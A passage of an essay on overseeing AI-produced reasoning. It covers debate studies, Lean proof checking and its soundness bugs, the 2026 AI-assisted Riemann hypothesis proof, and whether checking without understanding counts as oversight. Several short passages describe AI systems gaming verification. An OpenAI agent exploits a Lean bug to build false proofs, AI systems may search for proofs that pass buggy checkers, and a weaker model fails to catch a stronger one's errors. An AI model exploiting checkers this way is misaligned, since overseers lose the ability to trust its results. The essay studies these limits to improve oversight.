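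AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly when their instructions gave them a prior belief about the topic, which was false in half the cases. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this could be chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the larger models probably knew many of the facts already. If so, a judge who has never learned a concept might gain a lot from debate, provided the debate can convey the concept.

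None of the debate studies discussed here taught its judges a wholly new concept. Some of Carro's participants had probably never heard of mirror life, but the debaters could explain it in ordinary words.

An experiment could test this with computer-generated blades and an invented rule for which ones are dorvic. The researchers would know every correct label, and no participant could have met the concept before. One group would learn from random examples and another from examples that a debater had chosen to win a particular dispute. A third group would see the same slanted examples plus an opponent's corrections, and a fourth would get a lesson that the debater had prepared before learning which blade was in dispute. Each person would then judge one disputed blade. If the slanted examples raised the error rate from 20% to 35%, the researchers would need about 140 people per group for an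 80% chance of detecting the difference. The four groups would total about 560 people, only slightly more than Carro and colleagues recruited.

Detecting a difference wouldn't justify relying on any of these designs. In the discussion of prover-estimator debate, Barnes recommends using well-trained judges and testing whether the procedure gives the right answer with very high reliability. The researchers should also include rules that are hard to put into words, because a rule that fits in one sentence would be much easier to teach than a concept like "dorvic".

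## Checking every step by computer without following the ideas

A judge who can't learn a new concept in time may still be able to accept a mathematical derivation if a computer can check it. Mathematicians turned to such checks because some proofs are too long to referee. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. After four years, twelve referees could say only that they were 99% sure it was right. As Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* recounts, Hales then started a project to check the proof by computer, which ran from 2003 to 2014.

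### How a proof checker works

Suppose you want to prove that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 6 for every whole number *n*. In Lean, you write this statement, any definitions you need, and a proof, which usually includes shortcuts such as "simplify both sides". A large program called the *elaborator* expands the shortcuts into a complete proof in a minimal formal language. A much smaller program, the *kernel*, checks every step of that proof against fixed rules. Mistakes in the elaborator should do no harm, because the kernel will reject any bad proof it produces.

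Every proof starts from axioms, and Lean can list the ones that any theorem's proof depends on. Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms, which roughly let you treat equivalent statements as equal, choose a member from any collection that has one, and treat related objects as equal. If an author writes "sorry" in place of a missing proof, an extra axiom appears in the list.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows why the list of axioms matters by presenting a fake proof. By Lean's definition, a one-byte piece taken from an extremely distant position in a text is empty, but the compiled program returned the whole text. The fake proof combined these two results to show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which anything can be proved. It relied on an option that trusts compiled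 code, not on a fault in the kernel, and this option appeared in the list as a fourth axiom.

### When a kernel accepts a false proof

Kernels can be wrong too. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of this conjecture, which Lean's kernel accepted because of a bug. According to skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the bug.

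To guard against such bugs, people run several kernels written by different programmers in different languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. A separate checker called nanoda did not have the bug behind the Collatz "disproof". However, Lean's July release notes (2026) report that Kumar had also shown how one proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Lean's August release notes (2026) describe another false proof that both Lean and nanoda accepted, although the developers believe that a third checker, lean4lean, doesn't have the bug.

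Suppose each of two checkers would accept one false proof in 1,000. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only one in a million. That reasoning suits accidental errors, but an AI system that searches for anything the checkers will accept might find a proof that exploits a bug in each. OpenAI's internal models have already found one bug in Lean, which was fixed in August, and an OpenAI agent used it to build two different false proofs, though the checker nanoda rejected both. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* includes a bet that within a year, a false proof will survive scrutiny by both AI systems and people.

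It is safer to prove that the checker itself is correct. Two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. The formal proofs assume standard set theory, which almost all mathematicians accept.

### Why the reviewer may need to understand only the statement

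Suppose an AI system uses a coined term to prove the claim about *n*³ − *n*. It calls a number *trine* if it is the product of three consecutive whole numbers, such as 24, which is 2 × 3 × 4. It shows that *n*³ − *n* equals (*n* − 1) × *n* × (*n* + 1), so it is always trine, and that every trine number is divisible by 6. A reviewer who never read the definition of "trine" can still rely on the result, because the definition is conservative and so there must also be a proof that never mentions trine numbers.

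A bad definition inside the proof can't make a false statement provable either. If the system had defined trine numbers as products of two consecutive whole numbers, 2 would be trine, and the checker would reject the claim that every trine number is divisible by 6. If the system used the name "prime" for numbers that aren't prime, it would confuse anyone reading the proof, but it wouldn't affect a conclusion that doesn't use the word.

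If the final statement and the axioms use only terms the reviewer understands, the axioms are true and the checker works, the reviewer can accept the statement without following the proof. Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is an example. Anthropic reports that people wrote no Lean for it beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Claude agents wrote the rest, including about 30,300 intermediate theorems, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. A reviewer can ignore the intermediate theorems and read the goal, which is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* if *n* is greater than 2.

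### When the conclusion contains a coined term

If the system's conclusion is "*n*³ − *n* is always trine", the reviewer has to read the definition of "trine" and of every coined term that definition depends on.

Defining a concept in Lean can take a lot of work. A *perfectoid space* is an object from modern geometry, introduced by Peter Scholze. Hartnett's *The Effort to Build the Mathematical Library of the Future* describes how three mathematicians had to combine more than 3,000 other definitions to define it in Lean. If each definition had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a mistake, there would be a 95% chance of at least one mistake. The real risk is probably much lower, because many of these definitions are standard ones that mathematicians have used to prove thousands of expected facts. Nobody has yet tested the definitions in a new derivation this way.

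Terms can also go unnoticed in the axioms. In late November 2026, the startup Axiom Math extended the new proof of the Riemann hypothesis to more functions. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the extension passes its checks but relies on three extra axioms, each meant to state a published theorem. Someone still has to confirm that the axioms match those theorems.

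### Formal statements that missed their meaning

A formal statement can look familiar but mean something else. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line redefines "+" for whole numbers as multiplication, and the second proves that 1 + 0 = 0. Every step is correct, since 1 × 0 is 0, so Lean accepts the proof. The list of axioms contains nothing suspicious, and Lean displays the theorem as "1 + 0 = 0".

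That example was deliberate, but people also make such claims in earnest. In *MENTA v6*, González (2025) announced a complete Lean proof that a certain condition is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, "verified without sorry". Within five minutes, another user pointed out that the code contained only a placeholder for the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. The theorem therefore wasn't about the Riemann hypothesis.

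Experts can also disagree about whether a correct theorem is the one people wanted. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, which describes forces between particles, exists. This is part of one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize problems. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean code proves only "weak existence", which means roughly that some sequence of approximations has a limit, but not that the limit behaves as physicists need. The official problem description explicitly excludes weak existence unless the solver also proves further properties, such as a *mass gap*. There was a similar dispute over OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* calls the logic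 impeccable but notes that mathematicians disagree about whether the proof answers the original question.

A proof checker cannot settle these disputes because they are about which theorem someone should have proved. In the Yang–Mills case, the reviewer needs to know enough physics to see why the weaker sense of "exists" matters.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The largest test of the familiar-statement argument so far began on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is about the *zeta function*, which takes a complex number and returns another. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part ½.

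These zeros determine how far the number of primes differs from a standard formula's estimate. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) notes that the formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and is off by 38,262. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error at that size is below about 1.1 million, and it sets a similar limit for numbers too large to check by counting.

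Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no ordinary paper. The code also proves the *generalized Riemann hypothesis* for a wider family called Dirichlet *L*-functions. A timeline in the note runs from October 6 to November 16, so the main work took about six weeks.

The note gives some idea of the method. Mathematicians long ago proved a simpler relative of the hypothesis, in which polynomials play the role of whole numbers. One proof builds a polynomial that is zero many times over at each point you want to count. If a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a zero of multiplicity 10 at every such point, there can be at most 100 points. Anything like this multiplicity is hard to find among the whole numbers. According to Alpöge, Claude found a way to supply it using a long chain of *theta lifts*, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. He expects this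 step to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

### What the Lean and Mathlib communities checked

In December 2025, Rute complained that the Lean community had no clear notion of "correctness" for proofs whose authors might be cranks or AI systems, but by November 2026 it had one. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean". On November 21, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library Mathlib answered yes to all four in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints.

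**Is the statement right?** Alpöge and Claude proved a statement that was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll had described it more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is not 1 or a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½. Experts have to check details like the exception for 1. In ordinary mathematics the zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a value there. Loeffler and Stoll's project also used *L*-functions to prove a famous 19th-century theorem about primes, which is good evidence that its definitions aren't placeholders.

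Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, rebuilt it on a machine with no network connection, and ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that all 61.5 billion bytes matched.

To check that the code proves the intended statement, the communities wrote a separate file that contains only the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two programs then confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was identical to the one in that file. This rules out tricks such as redefining "+" somewhere in the 17 million lines.

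Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted the proof as valid. They ran on an exported copy, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda checked all 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other declarations behind them and found no errors.

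According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Sutherland also checked that the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. If Mathlib's version of the hypothesis had been subtly wrong, some of these checks would probably have failed. Xataka reports that he puts the chance that something is wrong at "approximately zero".

Checking every step by computer gives a reviewer who understands the statement being proved about as much assurance as any mathematical result has ever had. The Lean and Mathlib communities reached "full confidence" in a proof that nobody had read after one day, while referees needed four years to become 99% confident in the sphere-packing proof.

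### Shortening and explaining the proof

Alpöge wrote in his note that an attempt at a prose version had reached more than 250,000 pages, which he called "unreadable". Three days later he said that he had been joking. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which would still take more than three years to read at 50 pages a day.

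Much of that length was unnecessary. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions of the Lean proof, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. The compact version is 99.6% shorter than the original. Rubinstein confirmed that it proves exactly the same five theorems, and six kernels accepted it. A prose proof cut that much would need to be refereed again from scratch. Because the theorem statements here stayed the same, computers could confirm within a day that the shortened proof was still valid.

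A shorter Lean proof still isn't an explanation, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) points out. Rubinstein has been writing an explanation with help from Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. His 265-page draft of November 22 derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces this inequality to thirteen smaller claims, none of which it proves outright. The Lean code proves the hypothesis, but a reader of the draft can't yet follow the argument from beginning to end.

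Root.cz describes two longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI systems did much of the writing, and no independent person has fully reviewed either. Lean checks the formal proof but not these accounts, so a fluent explanation could misdescribe the proof without any checker detecting the error.

### Does the proof contain new concepts?

Nobody can yet say what ideas the proof relies on. Buzzard told Hindustan Times that mathematicians know the proof is correct, "but we just don't know what the proof is". Jonathan Keating, who had found familiar ideas in the earlier quasi-Riemann proof, said that at first glance this one used "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, another Oxford mathematician, thought it was too early to tell how much the proof builds new theory and how much it uses existing techniques.

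The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that proving the hypothesis would almost certainly take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI. The parts people have worked out so far look more like a new connection. Root.cz reports that Rubinstein's analysis links the primes to elliptic curves, complex multiplication and theta functions, all studied for more than a century. One central idea is to construct objects that are divisible by very high powers but limited in size. These two properties are hard to combine, because a whole number divisible by 2^20 is either zero or at least about a million in size.

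Rubinstein also states his thirteen unproved claims in classical terms. If he has translated them correctly, the main steps of the proof can be written in words number theorists already know, which makes the proof more like the functor example than the dorvic blade. The proofs of the claims could still depend on ideas that nobody has recognised or named.

Some mathematicians were unhappy with how Alpöge released the proof, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects their reactions. Maksym Radziwiłł said that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer this. Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof without fully understanding it. Their complaint is about understanding rather than truth, and Lean was never meant to provide understanding. Tao argues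 that mathematicians should now give less credit for being first to prove something and more for digesting proofs. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as wanting each result to have "its right proof rather than its first proof".

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet accepted the proof for its $1 million prize. In early December it moved the hypothesis from its "unsolved" problems to its "active" ones, according to HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*. The institute's rules normally require publication in a refereed journal, then at least two years for other mathematicians to examine the work.

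### A checked proof that experts also understand

Another proof from the same month passed both a computer check and human review. It proved the *Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture*, which implies that a quantum computer answering a yes-or-no question about most random inputs can't get by with exponentially fewer reads of the input than an ordinary computer. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof on the third day of a run, using an Anthropic model that isn't public. Lean accepted the proof. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had also gone through the proof and understood it.

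We can be about equally confident that the two theorems are true. The experts' understanding matters more for further work. Someone who knows why the Aaronson–Ambainis proof works can judge whether the same idea might settle a related question, or explain which assumption is essential to the theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, people currently have to ask an AI system to try the extension and then check the result, as Axiom Math did.

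People have also used Lean to better understand a proof they were unsure of. Scholze had "small lingering doubts" about one of his own theorems, so he challenged others to check it by computer. According to a slide deck from Lean (2026), Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze later described Lean as an assistant in navigating the "thick jungle" of the proof. However, Scholze had helped devise the proof and could explain its ideas to the team.

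### What can be formalised

Computers now seem able to check most existing mathematics. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom Math's AI agents turned the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. Computer programs are also well suited to this kind of checking because they are already formal objects. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes a general-purpose AI system that translated a widely used compression library into Lean and then proved it correct for every possible input. Engineers verify chip designs in a similar way, and researchers in France have used these methods to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits.

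Computer-checked proofs cover only what someone has formalised. In 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify all the core components of its SP1 Hypercube system in Lean. After a bug came to light in the system, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the project had proved strong security properties, but only for certain parts. Describing a system as "formally verified" is therefore incomplete without saying what was proved and about which part of the system.

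Claims about the physical world are harder to check because their support comes from measurements. The blade system could put its argument into Lean by declaring two axioms, "blade 638 is dorvic" and "dorvic blades do not crack within 10,000 hours", and the checker would accept the conclusion. The list of axioms would contain both claims the engineer was worried about. Defining "dorvic" by a neural network's score would remove only the first axiom, because no calculation on the scan alone can show how long real metal lasts.

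Formalising a much longer argument could still help the engineer. Suppose a 300-page derivation about turbine blades is mostly calculation but also makes six assumptions about metal. A proof checker could check the calculation and list the assumptions, leaving the engineer to find out what they mean and test whether they are true.

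## Whether checking without understanding counts as oversight

Suppose a proof checker accepts a long derivation and an airline acts on the conclusion, although no person has followed the ideas. Whether anyone has overseen the AI system that wrote it depends on what oversight is for. People use the word for at least four jobs:

- *Catching errors*: the reviewer stops conclusions that are false or don't follow.
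- *Noticing harmful aims or side effects*: a plan to prevent blade failures might work as promised but double the noise over a town, or steer every repair to one supplier.
- *Allowing correction*: someone can stop, change or reverse a decision, even after it takes effect.
- *Answering for the decision*: someone can explain it to the people it affects and take the blame if it was wrong.

A proof checker can be excellent at catching errors and still miss the noise over the town.

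### The argument that checking is enough

Someone who thinks the airline's derivation has had enough oversight might argue:

1. Oversight exists to stop people from acting on bad conclusions.
2. A sound checker stops every derivation that contains an invalid step.
3. The checked statement captures everything that matters about the conclusion.
4. So running the checker is oversight.

Premise 1 seems to cover only errors, but stopping bad conclusions could include stopping harmful side effects, since a plan that doubles the noise is a bad plan. On this broader reading, the argument depends more on premise 3, because the checked statement has to rule out noise as well as cracks. The broader reading still doesn't cover answering for the decision, since an airline may owe its passengers an explanation even when it was right.

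### Proofs that no person can survey

Philosophers have argued about something close to premise 2 since the 1970s, because of the *four-colour theorem*. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. That map would have to contain at least one of more than a thousand arrangements of regions, but none of them can occur in it. They used a computer to do the calculations for the arrangements.

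Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer proof of the four-colour theorem changed what a proof is. In Secco and Pereira's reconstruction of his argument (*Proofs Versus Experiments*, 2017), a traditional proof is convincing, can be put into formal logic, and is *surveyable*, meaning that a person can go through it. Nobody could go through the computer's calculations in a lifetime, so mathematicians have to trust that the machine worked, much as a chemist trusts an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that the four-colour theorem was the first theorem people knew partly by experiment.

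Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A good mathematician's argument is still a proof in the ordinary sense even if you can't follow it, and so is a computer's. Womack (1993), in *The Crucial Role of Proof*, similarly separates whether something is a proof from whether we can recognise it as one. This distinction seems right, but it doesn't help a reviewer much, because the reviewer's task is to recognise a proof.

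Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker gave a more useful reply, that calculations by people have empirical aspects too. A long calculation by hand is reliable only if the person doing it stays alert. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem partly through experience, but added that a computer's report can be more trustworthy than a person's. Appel recalled that in one early audience, people over 40 didn't believe a computer proof could be correct, while people under 40 didn't believe 700 pages of hand calculations could be.

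Prawitz's view has held up well. In *When is a computer proof a proof?*, Paulson (2023) still thinks it is legitimate to feel uneasy about relying entirely on software. But there are several independent checkers, some of them proved correct, so premise 2 is the safest of the three.

O. Bradley Bassler distinguishes two ways a proof can be surveyable. It is *locally* surveyable if someone can check each step, and *globally* surveyable if someone can grasp why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. The four-colour proof was globally surveyable from the start, because mathematicians knew why dealing with its thousand or so arrangements would settle the question. They left only the details to the computer. When a derivation depends on coined terms that nobody has learned, as may be true of the new proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even the best checker can confirm every step and still leave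 no one knowing why those steps are enough.

### What the statement leaves out

Premise 3 is much weaker. In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that formal verification would never play the part in software that proofs play in mathematics, partly because real programs have very complex specifications and keep changing. AI has since made verification much easier, but somebody still has to decide what to verify. The four-colour theorem can be stated in a sentence, but a full statement of what an airline wants from its engines would have to cover cracks, noise, fuel, cost, the safety of mechanics, and things that nobody has thought of yet.

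Coined terms make omissions harder to spot. An engineer who reads that thick-walled blades don't crack may ask about weight, because thick walls are heavy. If she reads that "dorvic" blades don't crack and doesn't know the term, she has no such clue about what to ask. The claim could be true but leave out that every dorvic blade corrodes twice as fast as the others.

Hindustan Times points out that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean, but a reviewer in those fields might still be able to make some smaller checks.

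### Verifying a claim without seeing how the AI reached it

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* studies what it calls *verifiability without transparency*. A person decides whether to accept an AI's claim by checking the claim's consequences or the argument for it, without looking inside the AI or reconstructing how it found the answer.

Suppose an AI multiplies two large matrices (grids of numbers), A and B, and gives the product as C. You can check that AB = C without redoing the multiplication by hand, which would be slower and prone to mistakes. You multiply both sides of the equation by the same random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time, whatever the AI does, so it passes five tests, each with a new random column, at most one time in 32.

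People also make mistakes in the quick tests. In the paper's example, a person does the full multiplication correctly about 94% of the time, so they could accept a wrong product up to 6% of the time. Five quick tests, each done correctly about 99% of the time, lower this limit to about 3%. Both reliability figures are assumed rather than measured.

To get a guarantee like this, the review has to meet four conditions:

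- The claim is either true or false, and it stays fixed during the review.
- Each check has a known limit on how often a false claim can pass it, however the AI answers.
- There is a known limit on how often the person does a check wrongly, even if the AI tries to make it confusing.
- The person accepts the claim only after passed checks have built up enough evidence to reach a threshold set in advance.

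The chance of accepting a false claim then stays below a level the person chose, such as 5%, even if the AI is trying to deceive them. To have a good chance of accepting true claims as well, the person needs an AI that usually gives adequate answers.

Random checking can take an impractical number of checks. A conference schedule might have to meet 100 requirements, such as never putting one speaker in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks only one of them, a random check has a 1% chance of picking it. An organiser who does 90% of checks correctly would need 332 random checks, all passed, to bring the chance of missing the broken requirement down to 5%. Going through the whole list twice would be quicker and would miss it only 1% of the time, if the organiser's mistakes on the two passes were unrelated. Random checks work better for the matrices because each test has at least an even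 chance of exposing a wrong product.

"Blade 638 will last 10,000 hours" is either true or false, so it meets the first condition. But nobody knows a set of quick checks that would probably expose the claim if it were false. The guarantee also covers only the formalised version of the claim and excludes contested judgements. Nobody has yet tested whether people can do the checks reliably enough.

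Questioning an AI isn't a substitute for such checks. In simulations reported in the paper, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, about its answers to difficult science questions. Haiku accepted 15% of the wrong first answers and 67% of the right ones without change. On a harder exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and only 25% of the right ones, so its approval was no sign that an answer was right. Perhaps Haiku couldn't check the hard claims and challenged only those it partly understood.

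### The argument that a clerk cannot oversee

Someone who thinks oversight requires understanding might reply:

1. An overseer must be able to object to a conclusion for reasons.
2. A clerk who applies rules to unknown symbols has no reasons of that kind.
3. So the clerk does not oversee.

Premise 1 is too strong if the job is only to catch errors. A smoke alarm detects fires well without having reasons. The premise is more plausible for the other jobs, since you can't object that a maintenance plan will double the noise unless you know what the plan does.

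Premise 2 is partly right. The clerk can object that no rule justifies line 412, which is a decisive reason to reject the derivation. A more charitable expert might miss this error, as with the two lemmas about calm sequences. But an invalid line doesn't show that the conclusion is false, and the clerk can't object that a valid conclusion is harmful or answers the wrong question.

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, describes the understanding that the clerk lacks. Mathematicians often feel they have verified a proof line by line without fully understanding it. Henri Poincaré wrote that they also want to know why the steps come in one order rather than another. Avigad proposes that understanding a piece of mathematics means having certain abilities, such as finding similar proofs or recognising where a theorem applies.

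One of his examples starts from the fact that 5 is 2² + 1² and 13 is 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares, 4² + 7². This always works, because

(*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) = (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)².

Anyone who knows school algebra can confirm this by multiplying out both sides, but the result still looks like a coincidence. Another proof uses numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1. If you multiply *a* + *bi* by its mirror image, *a* − *bi*, you get *a*² + *b*², which is called the *norm* of *a* + *bi*. The mirror image of a product is the product of the mirror images, so the norm of a product is the product of the norms, which is the theorem.

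Both proofs establish the same fact, but the second can also be adapted to similar problems. For numbers of the form *a*² + 2*b*², the same idea works with a number whose square is −2. A clerk who had only checked the first identity would have to wait for someone to provide a new derivation.

An overseer needs to understand a piece of reasoning to help correct it. Bessis observes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that published proofs are full of mistakes, but that people can usually repair them because the proofs mean something to their authors. A reviewer who checks the steps without understanding them can reject a broken derivation but can't suggest how to fix it.

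A defender of checking can reply that responsibility can rest with whoever chose the rules and the statement, since the clerk was never meant to be the overseer. We already accept this kind of arrangement with building codes. If a committee of engineers writes a code and an official applies it correctly to a building that later collapses, we may blame the committee. On this view, the official and the committee oversee the building together, although neither could do so alone.

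This reply is good only if the people who chose the statement understood it. If an AI system proposes a statement full of coined terms and a manager approves it, the manager does not know what they have approved. The arrangement also needs someone who can notice when a case differs from those the committee had in mind.

### One clerk and three derivations

A hypothetical clerk checks derivations against a rulebook, never accepting an invalid step or rejecting a valid one. The clerk doesn't know what any of the symbols mean. The clerk receives three derivations full of coined terms, though their final statements use only familiar words.

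The first derivation proves the four-colour theorem, and the clerk approves it. The mathematicians who chose the statement wanted to know whether it was true, and now they do. They can answer for it because they understand every word of it. A proof that computers can factor large numbers quickly might also contain a method for breaking widely used encryption, and the clerk could approve it without noticing. But most theorems have no such side effect, and for them the clerk and the mathematicians together provide enough oversight.

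**A bridge design.** The second derivation proves that under a list of loads, no part of a bridge carries more than half the stress it can bear. Every step is again valid, and the clerk approves it. But the list may be incomplete. Engineers designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge to withstand the steady push of the wind, but in 1940 the wind made its deck twist until it collapsed. The clerk checks only whether each step is valid, and so would not catch a missing load.

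An engineer who understands the design can ask about twisting before anyone builds the bridge. If lorries become heavier 20 years later, the same engineer can say which parts to strengthen. So the clerk has done part of the oversight, and the engineer has to do the rest.

The third derivation, about a public policy, proves that closing a village fire station and expanding one in town will reduce a county's average response time. Suppose 90% of calls come from the town, where the wait falls from 8 minutes to 7, and 10% come from villages, where it rises from 12 to 18. The average falls from 8.4 minutes to 8.1, so the statement is true and the clerk approves it.

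The villagers won't be satisfied, though they don't dispute the arithmetic. The county could add a limit on how long any area waits, and the clerk would then reject the plan if the limit were 15 minutes but approve it if the limit were 20. Someone has to think of the villages and choose the limit, and reasonable people will disagree about it. The councillors have to defend that choice to the villagers, and they can't do it by pointing to the clerk's approval.

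The clerk is equally reliable in all three cases. Checking without understanding can be enough for the theorem, but it is only part of overseeing the bridge and a small part of overseeing the fire stations. In those two cases, the statement being checked leaves out more of what people care about, and a better rulebook wouldn't change that.

### Whether understanding is the goal

Some mathematicians would say the clerk's approval falls short even for the theorem. Avigad quotes William Thurston, who thought the controversy over the four-colour proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness. In Thurston's view, people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. Mathematicians have kept working on the problem, and Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports that a new proof has given them important insights into graphs,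 the networks of points and lines they use to represent maps.

In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists made a similar case in a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that AI companies' push to solve famous problems harms mathematics.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, objects that many mathematicians, himself included, value understanding as a means of solving problems rather than the reverse. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and notes that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood. He compares this to satellite navigation, which lets people find their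 location without any expertise.

A reviewer doesn't have to decide what mathematics is for. Their position is closest to Gowers's, because understanding helps oversight mainly by letting people notice and correct mistakes. Nguyen's comparison to navigation works for the theorem but not for the bridge, because drivers soon find out if they've been sent to the wrong street, while an omitted load may go unnoticed until the bridge falls.

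The declaration raises another problem with leaving the checking to clerks. Its signatories point out that years of training teach people to ask new questions as well as find answers. Gowers agrees that people learn from working on problems they don't solve. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by studying the differences between successive cubes. He failed, but the attempt helped him understand polynomials much better when he later studied them at school.

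The people who decide which loads belong in a bridge's specification also need this kind of practice. Reviewers who only run a proof checker won't get it from their work, so an organisation that relies on them will need another way to train the people who write the statements to be proved.

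## Testing a new concept by its predictions, special cases and counterexamples

Nobody needs to know what dorvic blades have in common to notice that one of them has cracked. An engineer who never learns the concept can still test it from outside, by checking what follows from it in cases where she can find out the answer. She has four main ways to do this:

- *Prediction*: the system says which blades will crack in the next year, and the airline waits to see.
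- *Agreement with familiar concepts*: the system's verdicts match the engineers' own on blades they already understand well.
- *Search for counterexamples*: someone tries hard to find a dorvic blade that cracks early.
- *Shortening*: one claim about dorvic blades replaces many separate rules about alloys, coatings and repairs.

Claims about turbine blades can be tested this way, but that may be impossible for others, such as claims about how an AI system would behave in a disaster that has never happened.

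### Twenty correct predictions

Suppose the system uses "dorvic" to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about which blades will crack, and gets them all right. If it were guessing, with an even chance of being right each time, the chance of getting all 20 right would be 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

A perfect record on 20 blades may still be luck, because the system may have considered many concepts before choosing this one. Suppose it tried a million useless concepts on the same 20 blades, each no better than tossing a coin, and kept the one that did best. The chance that every one of them gets at least one blade wrong is (1 − 1/2^20)^1,000,000, or about 39%. So there is about a 61% chance that at least one has a perfect record by luck, and the engineer sees only that one. A neural network can sift through far more than a million patterns during training without anyone counting them.

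A useless concept has only a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of giving five correct answers about new blades. That chance doesn't depend on how many concepts the system tried, because the system can't have used those blades to choose one. A longer record could also reduce the chance of a lucky match to about 3%, and with a million candidates it would need 25 correct answers. But the engineer has to know how many concepts the system tried to work out how long the record should be, and she rarely will.

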